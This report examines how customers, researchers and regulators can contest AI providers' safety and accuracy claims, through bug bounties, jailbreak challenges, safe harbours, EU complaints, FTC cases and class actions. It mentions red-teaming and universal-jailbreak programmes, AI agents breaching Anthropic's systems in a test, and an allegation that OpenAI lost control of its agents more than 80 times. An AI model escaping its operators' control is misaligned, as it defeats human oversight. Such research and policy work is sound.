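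Any researcher can apply to the public programme, but the private one for biological risks is more selective. Its applicants state their affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to the July invitation from OpenAI (2026).

To qualify for OpenAI's bounty, a report must describe a flaw that the researcher can reproduce consistently and that OpenAI can fix through clear steps. Researchers may attack only their own test accounts. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes the company as saying it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". An attack that hijacks an agent must work at least half the time. An attack that made an agent give away a user's data in one attempt out of ten would not qualify, though few customers would consider that agent safe.

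OpenAI's own staff judge the reports. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward is $7,500, and OpenAI decides whether to pay and how much.

The safety programme follows the same basic rules as OpenAI's older security bounty. That bounty originally required finders to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI allowed them to disclose it, typically within 90 days, according to BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*. The biology programme is stricter because its non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*).

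Customers therefore often get a repair without being told about the flaw. If a researcher privately shows that a safeguard fails, the provider can fix it and leave its claim about the safeguard unchanged. A customer who relied on the claim for the past year doesn't learn that it was false, and can't check whether the failure did any damage.

### What providers pay for

The largest rewards are for conventional security flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that in November OpenAI raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than fourfold on average. The table includes the main AI programmes of three other companies as they stood in 2025.

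| Programme | What earns a reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security flaws in products such as ChatGPT | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaked company information, evaded account controls | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, biology | One prompt that defeats the safeguards on a whole set of questions (a universal jailbreak) | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A verified universal jailbreak | $25,000 |
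| Google, AI products, 2025 | Security flaws and harmful actions, but not jailbreaks | $30,000 |
| Microsoft, Copilot, 2025 | Security flaws in its AI assistant | $30,000 |

None of these programmes would pay the 200 deployers for showing that a model misreads more invoices than its provider claims.

Typical rewards are far below the maximum. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reports that OpenAI had rewarded 417 security reports by the time of publication, with an average payment of $590.95 over the latest three months. The safety programme had paid two rewards in its first few days, averaging $500. Google said in October 2025 that it had paid about $430,000 for flaws in AI products over two years, or around $215,000 a year. According to SecurityWeek, Google paid $17 million in bounties of all kinds in 2025, so the yearly AI figure is just over 1% of that total.

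### Whether looking for a flaw pays

Suppose a researcher who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere is deciding whether to look for a flaw with a $5,000 bounty. The search takes ten hours, which means giving up $1,000 in earnings, and has a 50% chance of success. A researcher searching alone can expect $2,500 on average, so the search is well worthwhile.

Only the first finder gets paid, however. If four equally skilled people search, there is a 94% chance that at least one succeeds, and each can expect to earn about $1,170 on average. A fifth searcher would lower the average payment to about $970, which is less than the time is worth. The bounty therefore attracts four searchers, who will probably find the flaw.

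Now suppose another flaw takes 200 hours to look for, with a one in five chance of success. The search costs $20,000 in time, so a researcher has a financial reason to start only if the reward exceeds $100,000. At OpenAI's safety maximum of $7,500, the researcher would expect to earn $7.50 an hour. The bounty therefore attracts four people to the easy flaw but nobody to this one, which may be more dangerous because nobody else will have found it.

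Rare failures can also take a long time to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations and each takes a minute to run and read, a tester needs about 167 hours, on average, to see one. Software can run the conversations faster, but someone still has to recognise the dangerous answer, and the provider may not be able to reproduce it.

People sometimes look for flaws in AI safeguards for less than their time is worth. In an early test of Anthropic's safeguards, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to win up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and none succeeded. A single $15,000 prize would have come to at most $5 for each hour the group worked. Some participants presumably wanted the challenge, the reputation or a job.

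Research on ordinary software suggests the same. *Hacking for Good* (2021), by Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng, analysed programmes on the bounty platform HackerOne and estimated that a 1% higher reward brings in only 0.1% to 0.2% more valid reports. At that rate, doubling the reward would add 7% to 15%. This weak response makes bounties affordable for small companies, but also suggests that OpenAI's increase will produce far fewer than four times as many reports. The estimate is less informative about very large rewards, which might persuade a professional team to spend a month on a problem it would otherwise ignore.

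Bounties have been good value for finding ordinary software flaws. Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner compared the Chrome and Firefox programmes in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013). Over three years, Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. Each programme cost less than $200,000 a year, which compared well with hiring full-time security researchers. Bounty hunters found 28% of the flaws listed in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Most of the rest came from other sources, such as the companies' own staff, so even successful bounties supplemented other testing rather than replacing it.

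### One failure is not an error rate

A bounty suits a claim that one example can refute, such as a claim that a chatbot cannot do something, because a tester can submit the example as a clear finding. It doesn't suit a claim that a model misreads at most one invoice in a hundred, because testing that requires counting the errors in a fair sample, and no bounty in the table pays for that work.

OpenAI's first bug bounty, opened in 2023, excluded the behaviour of its models. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes Bugcrowd, the company that hosts the programme, as saying that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI has since added safety problems, but mostly those that resemble discrete, fixable bugs. An overstated accuracy claim doesn't qualify, because the remedy may be a better model or a lower claim.

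A provider could offer a reward to anyone who shows that its error rate is higher than stated. But testers would have an incentive to choose difficult invoices, so the rules would have to fix the sample in advance. The rules would also have to account for repeated attempts. If the claim is exactly true and 20 teams each test it at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them "refutes" it by luck. To keep that chance at 5% overall, each team would have to meet a threshold of about 0.26%, which requires a larger and more expensive sample.

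An unclaimed bounty is also weak evidence that a product is safe. It may mean that there is no flaw, that the reward is too small or that few people looked. Anthropic's unclaimed bounty was informative because the company reported that participants had spent 3,000 hours on it. Even so, when Anthropic opened an updated version of the safeguards to the public for a week in February 2025, four people passed every level of the challenge, and the company paid out $55,000.

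### Bounties that customers or governments fund

Customers could set the scope if they funded the bounty. Suppose the 200 deployers offer a prize for proving that the accuracy claim is false. The test costs $400,000 and has a 50% chance of success, so a tester needs a prize of at least $800,000 to break even on average. Each deployer would pledge $4,000 and pay only if the test succeeded, in which case it would come out $6,000 ahead.

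The prize moves the risk of a test finding nothing from the deployers to the tester, but it doesn't stop free-riding, since a deployer can still leave the pledging to others. It may also be an expensive way to buy one test. If two testers compete and each is equally likely to finish first, the prize must be $1.6 million for each to break even on average. An ordinary contract with one tester would be cheaper, unless the deployers don't know what to look for and want many people to try different things.

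Since 2005 the Zero Day Initiative, now part of Trend Micro, has paid researchers for flaws they find in other companies' software. It reports each flaw to the software's maker and protects its own customers while the maker prepares a fix. Only those customers benefit at first, which helps sell Trend Micro's products, but the software's other users benefit once the fix is out. A firm that sells monitoring tools for AI models could perhaps buy flaws in those models in the same way. It would have more trouble doing this for accuracy claims, because it can't sell a filter that makes a model read invoices correctly.

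Governments have funded bounties too. In 2019 the European Commission offered about €850,000 for flaws in open-source programs that EU institutions used, such as the password manager KeePass. Everyone who used the programs benefited, and nobody needed a company's permission to test them because the code was public. In 2024 the US Defense Department offered $24,000 in prizes for finding bias in a chatbot. A public bounty could cover failures that providers' own bounties leave out. But most leading AI models run on their providers' computers, and a government prize doesn't by itself give anyone the right to attack those computers.

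### Testing without an invitation

Outside a bounty programme, a tester's contract with the provider determines what the tester may do. Software companies have for decades used contracts to prevent unwelcome comparisons. In the early 1980s, David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then began forbidding customers to publish such results without its consent. Other companies copied the term, which became known as a DeWitt clause.

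Courts have done little to limit clauses that restrict customers from publishing test results. The security software company Network Associates told customers not to publish reviews or test results without its permission, and in 2003 a New York court found the wording deceptive and barred the company from using it. The decision was based on that wording, so it did not outlaw such clauses in general. Amazon's cloud terms are more reasonable. They let customers publish comparisons if they include everything needed to repeat the test and allow Amazon to test the customers' products in return.

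AI providers' terms can deter testing even if they don't mention benchmarks. A ban on trying to get around safeguards is a reasonable way to prevent misuse, but good-faith testers may have to get around them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) reports that some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action for such work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts the freedom to run hostile tests without losing access as part of an evaluator's independence. Among the 12 African evaluation projects in that study, teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computers, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence.

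Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds of safe harbour. Under a legal safe harbour, the provider promises not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical one, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. Providers can't easily tell researchers from attackers by their prompts, so universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals against suspensions.

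A safe harbour can make a test worth paying for, though it provides no money. The bank that would gain $100,000 from a challenge didn't make one because it feared losing its contract. The provider could remove that fear at no cost by credibly promising not to end the contract. The bank might still worry that the provider would raise its price at the next renewal, which a safe harbour for researchers wouldn't prevent.

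AI companies have only partly adopted such protections. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that most of the companies they examined protected only security research, if anything. OpenAI extended its legal protection to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of their proposal. The same protection presumably applies to tests within the scope of OpenAI's safety bounty, since that programme follows the rules of its security bounty. Cohere allowed hostile testing but gave no explicit legal assurance. Researchers who test jailbreaks without an invitation therefore can't count on legal protection, though someone measuring how often a model misreads CVs should rarely need it.

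Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop at which Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that legal protections for security testing need to explicitly cover problems such as bias and harmful output. Otherwise, a researcher who breaks into a chatbot's database may have clearer protection than one who shows that the chatbot discriminates.

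Testers also need someone to report to. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that when a flaw lies in a model that many companies build on, it isn't clear which of them a researcher should notify. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, programmes with a broad scope, and a shared system that passes each report to every company the flaw may affect. In the hiring example, a report that the model misreads CVs would then reach the recruitment-software firms as well as the model's provider. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a related scheme at the workshop that includes an adjudication process, so the company at fault wouldn't be the only judge of whether a flaw was real.

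A provider's promise can't protect testers from other parties, such as a government. In June 2026 Anthropic asked a prominent security researcher to help assess Amazon's concerns about Anthropic's newest models. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the US administration, in a dispute with Anthropic over the models, then portrayed the researcher as a "radical Democrat". According to Axios, this raised the question of whether the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research.

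### Cathedral and Anthropic

A dispute in October 2026 showed how much depends on who interprets a programme's rules. Cathedral, a security start-up founded earlier that year by four former staff members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through software Anthropic had bought for tasks such as sales and personnel, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Cathedral was testing under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers.

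Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but called it limited, saying Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic said Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the purchased tools. Anthropic also said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and had cut off access the same day.

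凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of the Washington Post's reporting, says Anthropic accused the start-up Cathedral of not fully following the bounty rules and not truthfully disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

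Both complaints could be justified. A company needs a full account of what a tester touched to know what might have leaked, so incomplete disclosure would be a serious breach. But the flaw was real either way. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's request and concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. The route went through purchased software, and although Anthropic can invite people to attack its own systems, it can't give permission on behalf of its suppliers. The two companies could probably establish what the agents did from their logs, but the company that runs a bounty programme normally decides whether a tester broke the rules.

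The dispute concerned Anthropic's corporate security rather than a safety claim about its Claude models, but it shows why a finder might value publicity more than the bounty. Investors had valued Cathedral at $1.4 billion, according to Tangermann, and a public report about a famous company advertises what the start-up sells. On November 2, a week after the story broke, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test its defences. An independent researcher in a dispute with a provider over the same rules would gain far less from the publicity and could lose the account needed for the next test.

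## Complaints to regulators and advertising bodies

A customer who complains to a regulator pays only to prepare the complaint, and taxpayers pay for any investigation. A regulator may also have the power to demand records that customers and bounty hunters can't see, which would let it check a provider's claims about its safety processes.

Complaining is cheap, but customers can still free-ride on whoever does it. Suppose ten companies make recruitment software with the same model, and a correction to the provider's accuracy claim would be worth $50,000 to each. A well-argued complaint costs $10,000 in lawyers' and engineers' time and has a 30% chance of success. Each company's expected gain from a complaint is $15,000, so filing one is worthwhile, but each would do better if a competitor filed it. The volunteer's dilemma formula gives a 64% chance that none of the ten complains.

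### The EU channel for companies that build on a model

On 31 July 2026 the European Commission published a channel for downstream providers to complain about providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The channel is based on Article 89(2) of the EU's AI Act.

The maker of the recruitment software can use this complaint channel. A bank that builds its own invoice reader on a bought model probably can too, because the Act also treats a company as a provider if it develops a system for its own use. A bank that subscribes to a finished invoice reader can't, because it is only a deployer.

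The complaint must concern Articles 53 to 55 of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), these articles require model providers to keep technical documentation, give downstream providers certain information, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

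The complainant emails a signed form to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Article 89(2), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the complaint must give a contact point for the model provider, describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why the complainant thinks the provider broke them. The Commission encourages supporting documents but doesn't require a test. A software maker could start with the documentation it received and a set of misread CVs, without paying to measure the error rate precisely.

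### What the Commission can do next

The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers three weeks later. The office can send such requests without a complaint.

If documents aren't enough, the European Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission demand the same access as the provider's own employees, including to the model's weights, which is far more than any customer in the earlier examples had. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

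The Commission can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the Act's preamble (as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Before fining a provider, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

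The complainant has few rights in this process. If the Commission opens proceedings because of a complaint and later wants to drop them, it must first hear the complainant's views. But the procedural rules don't require it to open proceedings, and they give the complainant no compensation or share of a fine.

Other customers may not learn much either. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) asked the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluations. Uuk heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. The final rules do not require the Commission to publish these summaries. If it gets a provider to correct its documentation without announcing it, every company that receives the new version benefits but may not learn why it changed.

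### Customers and claims that the channel leaves out

Neither the employer who uses the recruitment software nor the rejected applicant can file a complaint under Article 89(2). Both can use the European Commission's general *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but it excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55 and covers only AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises. These are mainly systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems built into the largest online platforms.

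Complaints about most other AI systems go to national authorities. An employer could ask one to examine the recruitment software itself, but the authority may have little to enforce until 2027. The EU has postponed its deadlines for high-risk systems to that year, according to PPC Land, a digital marketing news site.

A false claim does not automatically breach Articles 53 to 55. The software maker has a good argument if the model provider put its one-in-a-hundred error figure in the documentation it gave them, because that documentation is supposed to explain what the model can and can't do. If the figure appeared only in an advertisement, the complaint is much weaker, and consumer or advertising law is a better fit. These articles don't cover misleading claims about finished products, such as Epic's accuracy range for its sepsis model.

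The channel is better suited to claims about how a provider tested an advanced model. The Commission can compare the provider's documentation with its records, and the Act allows fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information. But a downstream provider rarely has evidence about what happened inside the model company. Employees have that evidence and can report it anonymously through the Commission's separate whistleblower tool.

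### The cost of being named

A downstream provider can't complain anonymously. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, but if the accused provider faces a fine, its right to defend itself includes seeing the evidence.

Under the procedural rules, the accused provider can ask for the file once it has received the preliminary findings. It gets every document mentioned in them, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the whole file without redactions, but may not share its contents with their client. Anyone who voluntarily gives documents to the Commission agrees to this access.

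Uuk had asked for a rule making complainants' identities confidential by default. The final regulation has no such explicit rule, although the Commission might still be able to redact a name as "other confidential information". Redaction may not help much if the complaint describes a use that only one customer makes of the model, such as sorting Portuguese CVs. PPC Land reports that, according to the channel's privacy statement, the parties concerned obtain access to the file and the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing it.

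Uuk argues that downstream providers often depend so heavily on a model that fear of retaliation could keep them from complaining. The model's provider could give them worse access, charge them more or end the service. In the example of the ten software makers, a complaint was worth $5,000 more than it cost. If there is a 3% chance that the provider cuts off the complainant, and switching models would cost $300,000, the expected loss is $9,000, which is more than the complainant would gain.

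Uuk doesn't cite a case in which a provider has retaliated. Retaliating during an investigation would also be risky, because it would give the Commission and other customers a reason to distrust the provider. But fear of retaliation could still keep a customer quiet, because a price rise at the next renewal would be hard to link to the complaint and a small software maker couldn't afford to fight it.

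Complaining together would help, and the published rules do not appear to prohibit all ten companies from filing the same complaint on the same day. Each would then pay $1,000 for the drafting and could expect a net gain of $5,000, even if the risk of retaliation stayed at 3%. That risk would probably fall, because a provider is less likely to punish ten customers than one. Each company would still be tempted to leave the complaint to the other nine.

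No complaint under Article 89(2) seems to have become public by early December 2026. The channel is only four months old, and some complaints may exist that are not public, since the Commission handles them confidentially. The concern about retaliation persists. In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), published in November, Uuk and a colleague called for stronger protection of people who give the Commission information about AI systems.

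### Federal Trade Commission cases

In the United States, anyone can report a misleading claim to the FTC for free. The agency uses these complaints to decide what to investigate, but it doesn't resolve them individually.

The FTC has brought several cases over what companies claimed their AI products could do. All five companies in the table settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

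| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | What customers got |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, 2024 | Its chatbot was "the world's first robot lawyer" | The company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a lawyer | Notice to past subscribers; the company paid $193,000 |
| Evolv, 2024 | Its scanners detected all weapons and ignored harmless items | They missed some weapons and often flagged harmless items | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
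| IntelliVision, 2024 | Its face recognition had no racial or gender bias | The company lacked the evidence to say so | No payment; a ban on unsupported claims |
| accessiBe, 2025 | Its tool could make any website meet accessibility standards | The tool didn't do this | The company paid $1 million |
| Workado, 2025 | Its AI-text detector was 98% accurate | Testing found 53% on general content | An email about the settlement |

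In August 2025 the agency also sued Air AI, which sold software for automated phone calls, but mainly over the earnings and refunds it had promised buyers.

Evolv's customers had the most at stake. Gizmodo reports that about 800 schools in 40 states used Evolv's scanners. According to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*, the company claimed that the scanners were more accurate than metal detectors and could cut staffing costs by 70%. The FTC's examples of missed weapons included a seven-inch knife used in a school stabbing.

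Journalists had exposed much of this before the FTC acted. In 2023 the BBC reported on a stabbing at a New York school that used the scanners, and the local superintendent said the system "truly, truly does not find knives". In 2024 the BBC also found that Evolv had falsely claimed the UK government had tested its technology. The FTC announced its case that November. A regulator can shift the cost of enforcement to the public, but may still depend on someone else to pay for the first evidence.

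The FTC's settlement with Evolv let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. This was valuable to customers locked into several years of payments, but Holyoak (2024), then an FTC commissioner, opposed the right to cancel while supporting the complaint. Evolv told the BBC that the agency had not challenged the technology's fundamental effectiveness. NYU's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* reports that most customers stayed with Evolv and many said they were satisfied. They may have found the scanners useful despite their being less accurate than advertised, or had nothing better to replace them with.

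FTC orders can be undone after a change of government. In July 2025 the Trump administration told the agency to review its past orders and seek to undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its year-old order against Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce detailed fake reviews. That case concerned what people could do with the tool, so it isn't a close precedent for false accuracy claims. The orders against Evolv and Workado appear to remain in force. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, explains that the FTC brought the Evolv case under a provision that sends it to court. That makes the Evolv order somewhat harder to undo, because a judge would have to agree to lift it, whereas the FTC can set aside the Workado order by itself.

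### Eight states against OpenAI

State attorneys general can act when the FTC doesn't. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main allegation is that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe.

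Some of the disputed statements are much easier to check than others. The states object to OpenAI calling its product "trustworthy and reliable", which is too vague to count as a safety claim. They also allege that OpenAI broke a pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research. OpenAI's internal records could confirm or refute that allegation. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. A court would have to decide what counts as adequate testing before it could find that claim false.

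OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Fortune notes that all the allegations may concern events before August, when the company introduced a version for teenagers. The states respond that it is far from clear the current version is any less dangerous. Vendors similarly object to published tests on the grounds that the product has since changed, but an update doesn't make an earlier statement true.

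The suits also show how public authorities can share costs. The eight states use the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. Each state still has to pursue its own case, but it doesn't have to research and write everything from scratch.

Users could get money from a state's lawsuit without having complained or tested anything. Arkansas wants OpenAI to repay users and to pay damages and $10,000 for each violation, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. But the suits focus on children and the general public, so they would do little for a business whose model misreads invoices.

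California's suit over OpenAI's escaped agents followed in November. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A customer could not have forced OpenAI to disclose that number.

### Advertising self-regulation

Companies can also contest a rival's claim without going to a government. The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the American non-profit BBB National Programs, judges whether companies can support what they say in national advertising. Competitors bring most of its cases and pay a filing fee. Consumers can complain too, and NAD's staff can start cases themselves.

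The advertiser must show that it has a reasonable basis for its claim. For the 200 deployers who doubt their provider's accuracy figure, this could replace the $400,000 test, since the provider would have to produce its own evidence. But NAD can't compel the provider to hand over records, so it works mostly with what the two sides submit. If the evidence is weak, NAD recommends that the advertiser change or drop the claim, but it can't award damages or impose fines. Most advertisers comply. If one refuses to take part or to follow the recommendations, NAD can refer it to the FTC.

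In April 2025, NAD recommended that Apple stop advertising certain AI features as "available now" or make clear which of them were not. In June 2025, it examined Microsoft's claim that between 67% and 75% of users of its Copilot assistant said they were more productive. NAD found that the underlying study measured how productive people felt rather than how much they produced, and recommended that Microsoft drop or change the claim. Both companies disagreed with parts of the findings but agreed to follow the recommendations. NAD started both cases itself, so no customer or competitor had to pay for them.

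A rival that could win customers has a stronger motive to pay for an NAD case than any of the 200 deployers. If the fee and lawyers cost $100,000, a rival that earns $30,000 a year from each customer would recover that within a year by winning four deployers. It also doesn't depend on the accused provider for its model, so it has less reason to fear retaliation. But it will challenge the claims that lose it sales, so a false statement about testing may go unchallenged if buyers ignore it.

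Anyone, including a competitor, can complain to Britain's Advertising Standards Authority for free. A levy of 0.1% on the cost of advertising space provides most of its funding, and a separate body collects the money so that the authority doesn't know which companies have paid. The authority doesn't name members of the public who complain, but it generally names competitors who do. Like NAD, it can get a misleading claim withdrawn but can't compensate customers who relied on the claim.

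## Class actions and other group lawsuits

In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint and can win compensation for all of them. The customers don't have to raise money in advance, because the lawyer pays for the case and recovers the cost from any money it brings in.

### How the fee makes every customer contribute

The US Supreme Court settled the principle in the 1880s, in *Trustees v. Greenough*. Francis Vose held railway bonds backed by a Florida land fund and spent years suing the fund's trustees for squandering it. His success benefited all the bondholders, but he alone had paid the lawyers. The court let him recover his legal costs from the fund, so the other bondholders paid their part by receiving smaller shares.

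In a modern class action, the law firm takes the risk that Vose took. It advances the costs and earns nothing if it loses. If it wins, it asks the court for a percentage of the common fund, which is the money recovered. In American class actions for damages, everyone who fits the court's description of the class usually belongs to it unless they opt out. A customer therefore can't save money by leaving the work to others, because opting out to avoid the fee also means giving up a share of the fund.

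Suppose the false accuracy claim led each of the 200 deployers to overpay by $10,000, or $2 million in total. A lawyer sues for all of them, pays $400,000 for the test, and asks for 25% of whatever the provider pays, plus the cost of the test. The amount left for the deployers depends on how much of the $2 million the provider pays.

| Provider pays | Lawyer's fee | Repaid towards the test | Left for each deployer |
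|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million (all of it) | $500,000 | $400,000 | $5,500 |
| $1 million (half) | $250,000 | $400,000 | $1,750 |
| $220,000 (11%) | $55,000 | $165,000 | $0 |

With a full refund, each deployer contributes $4,500 to the case. That is more than the $2,000 each would have paid if all 200 had split the cost of the test, but no deployer has to persuade the other 199 to contribute. The lawyer also has a stake of up to $500,000, fifty times that of a single deployer, so the stakes are less unequal than those between a patent holder and a lone challenger.

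The lawyer would probably still turn the case down. With a one in two chance of winning the full $2 million, the lawyer can expect a fee of $250,000 and a loss of $200,000 on the test, which leaves $50,000 to pay for the work. That covers 100 hours at $500 an hour. If the case took 1,000 hours, the lawyer would need 560 deployers instead of 200 to break even. A class action gets around free-riding only when the customers' combined losses are large enough to interest a law firm.

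### Apple's delayed Siri features

In June 2024 Apple presented a more capable version of Siri, its voice assistant, which it then used to advertise new iPhones. In March 2025 it announced that the new features would be delayed, and within two weeks a buyer named Peter Landsheft sued. *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (Clarkson, Danitz and King, 2026) describes each stage of the resulting class action in unusual detail, though the account is one-sided because the buyers' lead lawyers wrote it.

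Seven more suits soon joined Landsheft's. Even when customers have reason to wait for someone else to sue, law firms have reason to file quickly, because the firms that lead a case do most of the work and earn most of the fee. The judge put three firms in charge. Their combined complaint ran to more than 200 pages and named 69 buyers. It also cited the National Advertising Division's finding against Apple, which the buyers had not had to pay for.

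The next stage was disclosure, in which each side can demand documents from the other. Apple objected to many of the requests but eventually handed over 14,471 documents, answered written questions and let the lawyers interview an employee.

Apple argued that it had delivered more than 20 other AI features and had said from the start that they would arrive over time. It also said that buyers would have no loss left to claim once the new Siri arrived. That argument had worked in 2013, when a judge refused to let Hewlett-Packard customers sue as a class, partly because a software update had given them what they had paid for. AI providers could often argue the same because they update their products constantly.

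The judge normally decides next whether the case can go ahead for the whole group, a step called certification. The class must be large, its representatives must have typical claims and no conflicts of interest, and the questions all members share must outweigh those that differ from person to person. Apple never contested certification, because the two sides settled first and Apple agreed to a class for the settlement only.

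Apple agreed to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing. Buyers of about 37 million phones can claim $25 a phone, which can rise to $95 if few people claim or fall if many do. None of the money goes back to Apple.

The lawyers' experts had surveyed consumers about how much more they would pay for a phone with the improved Siri. From the responses, they estimated damages at 5.5% of the price, or $61.06 a phone and $2.26 billion in all. The settlement is about 11% of that total.

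Even so, Lake (2026) reports in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* that the lawyers expect claimants to get the full $61.06 or more. They can get that much only because most buyers won't file claims. After fees and costs, the fund can pay $61 on about 2.8 million phones, fewer than 8% of the total. In four earlier technology settlements that Clarkson and colleagues list, between 2.6% and 18% of the class filed claims. Buyers who neither claim nor opt out give up their right to sue Apple over the features and leave more money for those who do claim.

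The settlement caps the lawyers' fee at 28% of the fund, or $70 million, plus up to $600,000 in expenses. The lawyers filed their fee request in November 2026, but the judge will not consider final approval until 24 February 2027. If the fee is $70 million and claimants get $61 a phone, the lawyers will receive about $25 for each claimed phone.

### Tesla's self-driving claims

Thomas LoSavio paid Tesla an extra $8,000 for driver-assistance features on a new car, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). In October 2016, Tesla had begun saying publicly that its new cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. LoSavio says that was false, and Tesla denies it. An $8,000 claim wouldn't pay for experts on self-driving hardware. But if 3,000 owners had each paid that much, their claims would total $24 million, and a 25% fee for their lawyers would be $6 million.

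In 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead as a class action. Tesla had objected that no label or traditional advertising campaign had put its hardware statement in front of every buyer. The law professor Tushnet (2025) writes in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* that the judge disagreed because the statement had been on Tesla's Autopilot page from October 2016 until August 2024 and on other pages for part of that time, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had publicised it himself. The judge did not find the same wide exposure for Tesla's statement that one of its cars would soon drive itself across the country.

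On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, threw out her order. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the three judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement on Tesla's website. The court didn't decide whether the statement was false, and the underlying case continues.

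The buyers have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case and clarify when customers can sue as a class over deceptive advertising, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. The court does not seem to have published a decision on that request by early December.

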